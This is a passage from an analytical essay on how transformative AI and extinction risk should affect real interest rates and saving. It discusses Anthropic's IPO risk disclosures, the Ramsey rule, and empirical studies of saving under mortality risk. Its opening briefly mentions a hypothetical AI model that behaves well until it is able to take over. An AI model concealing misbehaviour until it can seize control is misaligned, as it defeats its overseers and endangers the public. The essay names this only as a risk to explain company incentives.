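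The risk of extinction can be high while the risk to a company's profits is low if no small accident comes first. A model that behaved well until it was able to take over would cause no lawsuits beforehand, and research into detecting such a model may bring in no extra customers. A company could also train away the misbehaviour that customers notice without removing its cause.

Companies also have a commercial reason to choose speed over caution, since being first brings in revenue and waiting usually doesn't. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The fear of losing business pushes the company towards that plan, whatever extinction risk comes with it.

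### What the companies tell investors

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. According to Ortutay, risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Mills puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Mills considers these warnings among the most extreme any company has given when going public.

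Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down the danger. It mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes at length a sentence that begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Both reactions are reasonable, because the language is startling for a share offering but mild for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe as high as 25%.

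The document's purpose explains much of this. A company has to tell buyers what could reduce the value of their shares, so Anthropic describes dangers to the public by their effect on its business. For instance, it lists safety incidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation as the consequences if its models improve too fast for its safety measures. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing leaves out most of the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Such a prospectus could inform voters and regulators.

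SpaceX's filing deals with xAI in more conventional terms. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) lists AI laws in the European Union, California and New York, and damage to the company's reputation from the "Spicy Mode" of its chatbot, Grok. Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reports that OpenAI submitted its S-1 confidentially in June 2026, so there is no public risk section to compare.

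Despite its warning, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they closed 17% higher on November 19, the first day of trading, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Investors may still have taken the danger seriously, since fear of extinction gives nobody a reason to prefer one company's shares to another's.

### Whether fear of extinction weakens prevention

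Caution often means delay, and delay reduces a plan's value more when there is extinction risk from other sources. Suppose the cautious plan would earn the full 120, but five years late. If we ignore ordinary interest, a 1% yearly risk from other sources reduces its value to 114, and a 5% yearly risk reduces it to 93.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, make a general argument out of this effect. They conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in avoiding it. In their model, humanity faces a constant risk of extinction, M, in each period, and each person faces a separate constant risk of dying, m. People have no other reason to prefer the present to the future. How much they value the next period depends on whom they care about:

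- **Only themselves.** They multiply its value by (1 − M)(1 − m), and it makes no difference to them which of the two risks kills them.
- **Their descendants as much as themselves.** Births now make up for deaths, so with a birth rate of b the multiplier becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If the population is constant, everything except 1 − M cancels.
- **Their genes.** A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so births make up for deaths only partly. The multiplier is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α, with α between 0 and 1.

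If the population is constant, each person has a 2% risk of dying each year, and α is one half, then a benefit that arrives in 30 years has the following weight compared with the same benefit today.

| Whom people care about | No extinction risk | 1% extinction risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only themselves | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Their descendants equally | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Their genes | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The extinction risk removes 26% of the weight in every row. Caring about descendants makes people more patient overall, but it doesn't reduce this effect, since the descendants would die too. Growiec and Prettner infer that people who acknowledge the danger will be less willing to pay now for protection that comes later. Less protection increases the danger, which makes people even more impatient.

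They argue for this last step in words, since nobody in the model chooses how much to spend on prevention. Adding that choice weakens the paradox. With a 1% yearly risk, people who care equally about their descendants expect humanity to last about 100 years, so cutting this year's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth a tenth of a year of everyone's wellbeing. With a 2% yearly risk, they expect 50 years, and the same cut is worth half as much. The paradox therefore holds for a cut of fixed size, but not for a programme that removes a tenth of this year's risk, which would be worth the same in both cases. And people who believe the risk is zero have no reason to pay for prevention, so acknowledging the danger must at first strengthen the incentive.

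Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, when people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. The exception is broad, because few people would fund a measure they expected to fail. The two economists had reached a more encouraging result in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where a planner acting for humanity chooses how much to spend on reducing the risk. The planner spends heavily and in some cases prefers not to develop transformative AI at all.

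The part of the argument about impatience is on firmer ground, because it doesn't depend on what people think of prevention.

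## Why expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates

People who doubt that they will live to spend their savings have less reason to save. People who expect to be much richer in ten years also have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does now. When many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates to attract savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish consider two cases, in which transformative AI brings either extinction or enormous wealth. They argue that if investors expect transformative AI, long-term real rates should be high whichever outcome they expect.

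Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published the argument on January 10, 2023, as an essay called *AGI and the EMH* (efficient market hypothesis), and turned it into an academic paper that November. The December 2024 version, retitled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, claimed more firmly that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term rates. The latest version dates from June 2026. The theory has changed little since the essay, and most of it is decades old.

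### The Ramsey rule

The argument starts from the Euler equation, which follows from the pricing rule, price = E(m × payoff). A safe bond that pays one unit of consumption next year costs 1/(1 + r), where r is the real interest rate. Putting that price into the rule and multiplying both sides by 1 + r gives:

1 = (1 + r) × E[β × (marginal utility next year ÷ marginal utility today)]

The left side is the value of consuming one unit today, and the right side is the value of lending it and consuming the repayment next year. If the right side were larger, people would lend more, which would push r down until the two sides matched.

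Suppose for now that everyone survives and knows how fast consumption will grow. Let g be the growth rate of consumption per person, and let marginal utility be proportional to consumption raised to the power −1/σ. The Euler equation then becomes:

1 + r = (1 + g)^(1/σ) ÷ β

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ, which equals −ln β, is the rate of impatience, or the interest people would want even if their consumption never changed. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, measures how willing people are to consume more in some years than in others. If the real rate goes up by one percentage point, they plan for their consumption to grow σ points faster. People with a low σ dislike uneven consumption, so only a high interest rate will make them accept it. (In Barro's formula σ meant something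 else, and the 2023 essay writes the rule as r = ρ + σg, with σ as the inverse of the one used here.)

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, Chow and colleagues calculate that growth of 1% a year implies a real rate of 2%, which is close to what rich countries have had. Growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%. At that growth rate, someone who consumes 100 this year will consume 130 next year, so an extra unit next year is worth only 100/130, or 77%, of an extra unit now. That person will lend only if the repayment is 30% larger than the loan, plus about 1% for impatience.

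A household can spend its future income early by borrowing from another, but households can't all do this at once, because next year's output doesn't exist yet. If everyone wants to borrow and nobody wants to lend, the real interest rate rises until people are content to consume only what is available now.

The result depends heavily on σ, which economists usually set somewhere between 0.2 and 2. The table keeps ρ at 1%.

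| Growth a year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 30% | 151% | 61% | 31% | 16% |

The lowest value of σ is hard to believe because it implies an 11% real rate at ordinary growth, while real rates in the essay's data on inflation-linked bonds never exceeded 5%. But even with σ at 2, if 30% growth were certain, the real rate would be more than three times the highest in that data.

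The rule describes only long-term rates. Over a year or two, higher rates often accompany slower growth, because a central bank that raises rates slows the economy while wages and prices are still adjusting. Over ten years or more, wages and prices have time to adjust, so expected growth should matter more. The argument is therefore based on yields on 10- to 50-year bonds.

The rule also requires growth to lower the value of an extra unit of consumption. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The rule can fail if, for instance, new products keep giving rich people something they badly want to buy.

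### Borrowing by companies

Interest rates depend on borrowing as well as saving. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin compared lower saving to a poor apple harvest, which raises the price of apples. He added that companies also want to borrow more when they expect AI to be profitable. Meta, for example, had issued a bond of about $27 billion. If companies try to borrow more while people save less, both changes raise the rate.

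Central bankers now debate whether AI will raise the natural rate of interest, or r*, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) quotes a speech in which Federal Reserve Governor Barr said AI would probably raise r*, because businesses would invest more and households expecting higher wages would save less. Barr had already raised his own estimate of r* slightly to allow for higher productivity.

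Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, and the former governor Stephen Miran take the opposite view. They think AI will expand what the economy can produce and hold down costs, so the central bank can keep real rates lower for some time without causing inflation. That may be right if the extra output arrives before people start spending more because they expect it. The Ramsey rule describes the reverse case, in which people expect to be richer and want to spend some of that wealth before the output exists.

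### Adding the risk of extinction

Let h be the chance that humanity goes extinct in any given year. The repayment on a loan is worth something only if people survive, so the Euler equation gains a factor of 1 − h:

1 = (1 + r) × (1 − h) × E[β × (marginal utility next year ÷ marginal utility today), given survival]

The same steps as before then give:

r = ρ + g/σ − ln(1 − h), or approximately ρ + g/σ + h

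A yearly extinction risk of 1% therefore adds about one percentage point to the real rate, and a risk of 5% adds about five.

Extinction risk cancels when investors compare two assets that pay on the same date, but an interest rate compares payments on different dates. People are alive to spend a dollar today but may not be alive to spend one next year, so the factor 1 − h applies only to next year's dollar and doesn't cancel.

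Chow and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose you think there's a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. At a real interest rate of 0%, you would want to borrow $10, because you would have to repay it only if you survived, making the expected repayment $5. You would want to borrow until the rate reached 100%, when you would owe $20 if you survived and the expected repayment would be $10.

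The extinction half of the argument needs fewer assumptions than the growth half, because it doesn't depend on σ or on whether rich people tire of consumption. The 2023 paper considers several families of economic models, including ones in which people can't insure against job loss and ones with overlapping generations. A higher risk of death raises the real rate in all of them, whereas the effect of growth disappears in a few.

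### Uncertain growth

Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow, and uncertainty gives people a reason to save. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to them if growth disappoints than if it exceeds expectations, so they put something aside in case it disappoints. If growth follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in logarithms) with average g and variance V, the rule becomes:

r = ρ + g/σ + h − V/(2σ²)

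The last term has little effect when fluctuations are ordinary. If growth typically differs from its average by 2 percentage points in a year, V is 0.0004, and with σ at 1 the term lowers the rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

Uncertainty about the average itself matters more, because the errors accumulate. An error of 2 points in one year's growth puts the estimated level of consumption off by about 2%, but the same error in average growth puts it off by about 80% after thirty years. The appendix to Andrews and Farboodi contains a version of the rule in which this effect grows with the length of the loan. If σ is 1, 2 points of uncertainty about average growth lowers the ten-year rate by 0.2 points and the thirty-year rate by 0.6 points. If σ is 0.5, the reductions are 0.8 and 2.4 points. So news about AI that raised expected growth slightly but made growth much harder to predict could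 lower long-term rates.

### When transformative AI is only a possibility

Putting average growth into the Ramsey rule can overstate how much a possible AI boom should raise real interest rates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that growth jumps to 30% now and stays there for thirty years, and an 80% chance that it remains at 1.8%. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the correct thirty-year real rate is about 3.5%, compared with 2.8% if there were no chance of a boom. Using the average growth rate of 7.4% in the rule gives about 8.4%.

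The bond's price is an average over possible futures, with the highest weights on those where people are poorest. After thirty years of explosive growth, an extra unit of consumption is worth less than a thousandth of what it would be worth after thirty years of normal growth. The boom therefore adds almost nothing to the price, and a bigger boom would barely change that. Nearly all of the bond's value comes from the 80% chance of normal growth, so its price is about a fifth lower than if normal growth were certain. A 20% chance of extinction would also lower the price by a fifth.

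That gives a simple formula for the size of the signal. If transformative AI makes a bond's repayment worthless with probability p, the price falls to 1 − p times what it was. Spread over the T years until the bond matures, the rise in its yield is:

increase in yield = −ln(1 − p) ÷ T

| Chance that the repayment becomes worthless before maturity | 5-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
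| 5% | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 4.5 points | 2.2 points | 0.74 points |
| 50% | 13.9 points | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

(These are continuously compounded rates, so the increases in ordinary yearly yields are slightly larger.)

The ten-year inflation-protected bond described earlier costs $751 and yields 2.91%. If investors suddenly saw a 20% chance that its repayment would be worthless to them, the price would drop to about $601 and the yield would rise to 5.2%, which bond traders would certainly notice. A 5% chance of extinction within thirty years would terrify most people, but it adds only 17 basis points to the thirty-year yield. That yield rose by about 200 basis points during 2022, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI.

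The signal is even weaker if AI brings growth and arrives shortly before the bond matures. Extinction makes the repayment worthless at once, while growth takes time to make people rich. With σ at 1, five years of 30% growth reduce the repayment's value to 29% of what it would be under normal growth, and one year reduces it to 78%. *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, an essay that looked for investors' expectations in the shares of companies such as Google, considers a 10% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. The table gives 1.1 points for the ten-year bond in that case. This is an upper limit, because an AI boom that began in the ninth year would barely affect the yield.

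The effect on long-term yields depends on whether the risk continues after the first decade. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% over the next ten years and zero afterward. The ten-year yield rises by 2.2 percentage points, but the thirty-year yield rises by only 0.74. If the risk instead continues at the same yearly rate, the chance of extinction within thirty years is 49%, and both yields rise by 2.2 points. In principle, then, the gap between short and long yields contains information about when investors expect AI to arrive. When the interviewer for Mercatus Center asked whether the eventual cold death of the universe should already be raising interest rates, Halperin replied that it should do so only for loans that run that long.

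### Long timelines or mispriced markets

For their 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues combined these elements in a spreadsheet model. They assumed that consumption grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, at which point there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. For the timing, they adapted forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. They set ρ to 1% and σ to 1, as above.

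With no chance of transformative AI, the model's real rate is 2.8% at every maturity. With Cotra's forecasts, the thirty-year rate is 5.9%, or 3.1 points higher. The simple formula gives nearly the same increase. The yearly chances add up to about 63% over the thirty years, so the formula adds −ln(0.37)/30, or 3.3 points.

The essay then tries other dates. The middle column of this table is not in the essay but follows from its assumptions.

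| Chance of transformative AI | Implied chance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 63% | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 87% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 98% | 13 points |

The last two results are large partly because the model keeps the yearly chance constant after the date in the left column. Someone who thinks that AI has an even chance of becoming transformative by 2032, and that progress will stall for decades if it doesn't, should expect the thirty-year rate to rise by about 2.3 points rather than 6.5. Many people who expect transformative AI soon probably hold a view between these two.

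The thirty-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had averaged 0.7% over the year. Chow and colleagues concluded from this low rate that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, anyone who recognised the error could profit when rates rose. They leaned towards trusting the market, but called their argument one model among several that a forecaster should consider.

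They were most confident about the shortest timelines, because some other force would have had to hold the thirty-year rate down by 6.5 points to hide an even chance of transformative AI by 2032. A chance of economic stagnation would not have been enough. When they added a 20% chance that growth would drop to zero by 2053, Cotra's forecasts still raised the rate by 2.1 points.

The case against longer timelines is much weaker. Without any AI, the model's rate was 2.8%, already 1.2 percentage points above the actual rate of 1.6%. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the error, which they call well known, and suggest comparing the model's rates with one another instead of with the market. But nobody can observe what the market rate would be if investors had never heard of AI. The error is slightly larger than the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so the actual rate can't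 show that investors thought such a chance was too high.

One of the essay's examples shows how much the simple model leaves out. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so a buyer who held it to maturity would lose about 70% of the money's purchasing power, as measured by the bond's own price index. The essay takes this as a sign that investors expected no AI boom. But if ρ is 1% and σ is 1, the Ramsey rule can produce that rate only if people expect consumption to shrink by 3.4% a year for fifty years. It's hard to believe investors expected this. Something else, such as fear of bad times or a need to hold safe assets at any price, must have lowered the rate by several percentage points, and it could also have masked the rise caused by investors expecting a moderate chance of transformative AI.

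In the 2026 interview, Halperin described the test more modestly than before, as a "simple gut check" that can rule out growth of 30%, or even 10%, in the near future. Growth of 5% would be astounding by recent standards, but Halperin thought it would be hard to detect in interest rates.

### Hope and fear raise the same rate

Real interest rates would rise whether investors expected AI to make them rich or to kill them, so a high rate alone would not show which they expected. In the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, growth of 5% instead of 2% adds three percentage points to the rate. A 3% yearly risk of extinction, which implies a 26% chance of extinction within ten years, adds the same amount. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the extreme case of unlimited plenty would affect the rate exactly as extinction does.

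In the 2023 essay's spreadsheet model, interest rates are similar whether transformative AI is aligned or causes extinction. With Cotra's dates, the thirty-year rate is 5.8% if alignment is certain and 6.3% if extinction is certain. The small gap exists because extinction takes effect faster than growth. If extinction were certain and researchers then found a way to guarantee alignment without changing the date, the rate would fall by half a percentage point.

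Real interest rates can help predict when transformative AI will arrive even if investors disagree completely about whether it will be wonderful or fatal, because that disagreement doesn't affect rates much. Rates are far less useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, since a rate of 6% would be consistent with almost any opinion about the danger.

Share prices don't reliably distinguish fear of extinction from expectations of a boom either. They could fall while real rates rose in both cases, because a boom might raise discount rates faster than profits.

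Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors, like those Barro studied, lowers the real rate instead, because people save more. In the earlier example of a boom and a slump, the safe bond yielded 5.5%. Adding a 1% chance of extinction raises the yield to 6.6%, but adding a 1% chance that consumption halves lowers it to 2.3%. If investors feared a 1% chance of each, the yield would be about 3.3%, and someone who knew only the Ramsey rule might conclude that investors had become more optimistic about survival.

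## Evidence that growth forecasts and fear of death change saving

Under the Ramsey rule, people save less when they expect to be richer and when they doubt that they will survive. Nobody has observed how people save when they expect 30% growth or extinction, so economists have tested both claims on much smaller changes in expectations, such as when growth forecasts move by a fraction of a percentage point or when people learn that they will probably die young.

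### Growth forecasts and real yields

In their November 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with growth forecasts across countries. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years. The data cover 89 countries, twice a year until 2014 and quarterly after that.

They measured ten-year real rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds in 14 countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil and Japan. For a much larger sample, they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from yields on ordinary bonds. They then estimated how many percentage points the real rate rises when expected growth is one point higher. Under the Ramsey rule, this coefficient should be 1/σ, which is 1 if σ is 1. Each range below covers separate estimates for GDP and for consumption.

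| What they compared | Coefficient, inflation-linked bonds | Variation explained | Coefficient, ordinary bonds | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60–0.65 | 21–27% | 0.19 | 1% |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50–0.99 | 2–6% | 0.23–0.42 | 1% |
| Changes over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 3–5% | 0.28–0.33 | 1–2% |
| Changes over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 3–10% | 0.82–0.89 | 4–8% |

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates based on changes most, because errors in measuring the level of a country's real rate partly cancel. Those twelve estimates average 0.53, which implies a σ of about 1.9. So if forecasters raise their growth estimate from 2% to 3%, the real rate should rise by about half a percentage point.

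Changes in a country's growth forecast explain very little of the change in its real interest rate, though, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that much else moves rates. This doesn't refute the Ramsey rule, since a real effect can be small relative to other influences. But their argument about AI uses interest rates to infer what investors expect, and that inference is weak when other factors cause most of the movement in rates.

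The fitted real rates are also oddly low. When forecasters expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, the estimates for inflation-linked bonds give a real rate of about −0.8%, while the Ramsey rule gives 3% if ρ is 1% and σ is 1.

Part of this gap may come from how the draft adjusts bond yields for the risk that a government won't repay. It estimates the chance of default from the price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, assuming that lenders recover 60% of their money. If the insurance costs 1% a year, the implied chance of default is roughly 2.5% a year, and the expected loss is 40% of that, or 1%. The draft subtracts the chance of default from the yield, but the expected loss seems to be the right deduction. That makes real rates look too low in risky countries. Many of those are emerging economies with high growth forecasts, so the error could also help explain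 why the coefficient for ordinary bonds is only 0.19. Chow and colleagues report that subtracting just the price of the insurance leaves their results significant and in the same direction.

They also dropped observations in which a growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys or a real rate moved by more than three points. Such jumps are often noise, and the coefficients keep their signs when these observations are included. But the main results exclude large revisions, which matter most for AI.

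A simpler comparison is between real yields and later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher yields tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But this finding rests on very little independent data. The US yields start in 1999, so by the end of 2022 only four year-end yields were followed by a full twenty years of growth data, and all four periods include 2003 to 2019. Ageing populations could also have lowered both growth and interest rates without either affecting the other.

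Chow and colleagues planned to test whether higher expected growth causes higher interest rates by using announcements of new patents, which might raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. They write in the draft that such announcements raise both later growth and real interest rates, but the section meant to show this gives no figures and ends with the words "In progress". They nevertheless claim in the abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term rates, which the regressions alone don't establish.

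### Why other studies find little or no link

Hamilton and colleagues, Lunsford and West, Borio and colleagues, and Rogoff and colleagues have all found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates. The United States has issued inflation-linked bonds only since 1997, so research on earlier periods has to reconstruct real rates from ordinary bonds and an estimate of the inflation investors expected at the time.

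Chow and colleagues object that Lunsford and West (2019) and Borio and colleagues (2022) estimate expected inflation from past inflation. These estimates can be badly wrong when inflation is changing quickly. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, so the method would have given 3.7% as the forecast for the next year. Professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A bond that yielded 5% would have a real yield of 1.3% on the first estimate and 2.3% on the second.

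This criticism is fair, but it can't explain a weak link by itself. Random errors in the real rate make an estimate less precise without pulling it towards zero. To hide a true effect, the errors would have to make real rates look too low when growth was high, as would happen if growth sped up whenever inflation was falling. Errors in measuring expected growth are more serious because they shrink the estimated effect. This happens when a researcher uses actual growth to stand in for expected growth, which treats unforeseen booms and slumps as if people had expected them. The Consensus Economics forecasts avoid this problem.

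Default risk distorts older data too. The historian Paul Schmelzing's archival estimates show real rates falling over several centuries, with a sharp rise during the Napoleonic Wars. Chow and colleagues suspect that lenders at the time feared they would not be repaid. If so, the rise reflects default risk, and part of the long decline may reflect only that governments became safer borrowers.

The two groups of studies can also get different results because they use different time horizons. A study that uses short-term rates and yearly growth will include the slowdowns that central banks cause by raising rates, so it may find a negative relationship between rates and growth. Using ten-year yields and forecasts mostly avoids this problem.

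These differences account for some of the disagreement, though probably less than Chow and colleagues hoped. Growth forecasts explain only 1% of the variation in real rates even in their larger sample, which uses the inflation forecasts and ten-year horizon they recommend. The sceptical studies are right that growth is a poor guide to real rates in ordinary times. Expected growth may still have some effect on rates that would become visible if growth forecasts rose by 10 or 20 percentage points.

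### Longer lives in Malawi

Most evidence on fear of death comes from individuals. Baranov and Kohler's *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment* studies the arrival of free AIDS drugs in rural Malawi. Clinics in the study area began to supply the drugs shortly before a 2008 survey, without adding staff or buildings. The paper compares people who lived near those clinics with people who lived farther away, before and after the drugs arrived.

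Living about 6 kilometres closer to HIV treatment, more than half the average distance, raised the share of people with any savings by 10 percentage points. It also led people to expect to live 6.0 years longer. Saving increased by a similar amount among people who didn't have HIV, and reported earnings did not change, so neither better physical health nor higher income explains the result well. Relief from stress may have contributed.

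Baranov and Kohler calculate that each additional year of life expectancy raises the saving rate by 0.2 percentage points, so six years raise it by 1.2 points. Average earnings in the survey were $81 a year, so that increase amounts to only about one dollar a year.

Theory doesn't settle whether expecting to live longer should make people save more or less. People who expect to reach old age need money for when they can no longer work. But people who expect more healthy working years can put off saving, and those who were saving for the costs of an AIDS death may stop. In Malawi the reasons to save more outweighed the reasons to save less, but that may not be true everywhere.

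A later experiment in Malawi tried to change people's beliefs about survival without changing their health. Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020), in *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, studied people aged 45 and over, who tended to be far too pessimistic about their survival. In randomly chosen villages, participants watched three short videos about people in Malawi living longer, then saw pictures of how many out of ten people of their age and sex would be alive in five and ten years. A year later, they were investing more than the comparison group in tools, seed, fertiliser and small livestock.

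Chow and colleagues describe this as evidence that higher life expectancy directly causes more saving. The experiment supports a less direct link, because participants did not change their beliefs about their own survival, either two weeks or a year afterwards. They became more optimistic about other people's survival, and raised their estimate of the chance that a healthy person like them would survive five years by about four percentage points. Ciancio and colleagues suggest that participants invested more because they expected others in their household to live long enough to benefit. The published version, *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024), focuses on sexual behaviour and also finds no clear change in beliefs about one's own survival.

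If their suggestion is right, people save partly for those who will outlive them, and extinction would remove that reason as well. In the experiment, though, participants heard the statistics in person, with pictures, and still didn't apply them to themselves, so a published estimate of the risk from AI seems even less likely to change how much people save.

### Shorter lives and less education

Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder of the nervous system, provides a cleaner test of how people respond to bad news about their life expectancy. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who started with the same risk of the disease, some of whom turned out to carry the mutation. Carriers completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1, so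 a 10% shorter life expectancy was associated with about 10% lower college attendance. According to Chow and colleagues, those who learned early that they were carriers were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

Chow and colleagues also cite research on Sri Lanka, where far fewer women died in childbirth after 1946. Each additional year of life expectancy there raised years of education by 3%.

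Education is a kind of saving, since students give up earnings now for higher earnings later. But many students borrow to pay for it. If expecting a shorter life makes them less likely to go to college, they borrow less, which by itself would lower interest rates. These studies are good evidence that people want a bigger reward for waiting when they may not live to collect it, but they can't show what happens to interest rates when the same fear makes some people save less and others borrow less.

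A US survey by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved a smaller share of their income. According to Chow and colleagues, this held after controlling for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability, and social and economic background. This is still only a correlation, since a gloomy outlook might lead people both to expect an early death and to save little.

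### Fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war would threaten everyone at once, so it is a closer comparison with extinction than any disease. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, proposed that a greater threat of war shortens people's time horizons and makes them less willing to postpone consumption. Slemrod tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for saving in the postwar United States.

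At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not. By 1989, the figure had fallen to 29%. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990, with 431 respondents by Chow and colleagues' count, to test whether the people who were most afraid saved the least. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving at all, and the same pattern held for changes in saving and plans to save. The relationship remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

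The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues gets the direction of this result wrong. It says that a higher perceived risk of nuclear war went with a higher saving rate, both in the 1990 survey and during the Cold War, and then reports a negative correlation across 19 rich countries in the 1980s. Russett and Slemrod found that fear went with less saving, and they describe the evidence over time and across countries as broadly consistent with their finding. The mistake may come from the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the clock closer to midnight when it considers the danger greater, so a positive correlation between minutes to midnight and saving is a negative correlation between fear and saving.

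All three results are in the direction the theory predicts, but none is strong evidence. The Cold War had only a few large swings in public fear, and 19 countries can differ in many ways that affect saving. The survey's controls may have missed some trait of people who worry about war.

Fear of nuclear war can also push saving in either direction. People who expect to die have less reason to save, while those who expect to survive in a ruined economy might save more, provided their savings would survive too. The finding that frightened people saved less suggests that the first effect was stronger. Extinction would leave no survivors, so fear of it should reduce saving more than an equal fear of nuclear war.

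### From small changes to extreme ones

One person's fear of death doesn't affect interest rates, because everyone else can go on lending. Chow and colleagues accept this and use the studies of individuals only as evidence that people who fear death save less. Extinction risk would affect all savers at once, as well as the children many of them save for, so these studies probably understate how much a widely shared fear of extinction would change rates.

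For someone who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years, an extinction risk of 1% a year shortens expected remaining life to about 33 years. That loss is slightly larger than the six years that people in Malawi gained from living closer to treatment. If saving falls by 0.2 percentage points for each year of life expectancy lost, this person's saving rate would fall by 1.4 points. How far that would push up the real interest rate depends on how strongly saving and investment respond to rates, which the Malawi study did not measure. The study also measured a response to good news, and people who have no savings can't respond to bad news by saving less unless they can borrow.

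A bigger obstacle is whether savers believe they are in danger. Respondents in Malawi typically attended three funerals a month, and a carrier of the Huntington's mutation has a definite diagnosis. Few savers have such strong reason to feel personally threatened by AI. Chow and colleagues reply that not all households have to look ahead, citing a model in which consumers are short-sighted but financial markets are not. In such a model, interest rates can respond to a danger that most people ignore. But studies of ordinary savers provide little evidence about whether the traders who set bond prices would act on a belief that AI is dangerous.

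The growth evidence has to be extrapolated much further. The regressions use forecasts that changed by half a percentage point or less between surveys, while aligned transformative AI would raise growth by about 28 points, from 2% to 30%. If the relationship held over that whole range, the lowest coefficient, 0.19, would add about 5 points to the real rate, and the average, 0.53, would add about 15. Either increase would be hard to miss, since real yields in the 2023 essay's data never exceeded 5%. If investors instead expected AI to raise growth from 2% to 4%, the same coefficients would add between 0.4 and 1.1 points, which is less than the thirty-year US real yield rose in 2022 alone.

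## Models in which rates stay flat or fall

The Ramsey rule assumes that growth makes extra consumption worth less to savers, but several economists have built models in which this assumption fails. In some, real rates fall while growth speeds up. In another, fear of losing out to AI pushes rates far above what the rule implies.

### New products

Suppose someone spends 100 a year on ten kinds of product, 10 on each. If their budget rises to 1,000 and shops still sell the same ten kinds, they will spend 100 on each and care little about buying more. If shops sell a hundred kinds by then, the person can still spend 10 on each, and an extra unit is worth as much to them as before, so being ten times richer gives them no new reason to save less.

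If n is the yearly growth in the number of kinds of product, the Ramsey rule in this example becomes:

r = ρ + (g − n)/σ

When new kinds of product arrive as fast as consumption grows, the real interest rate equals the rate of impatience, even if the economy grows by 30% a year.

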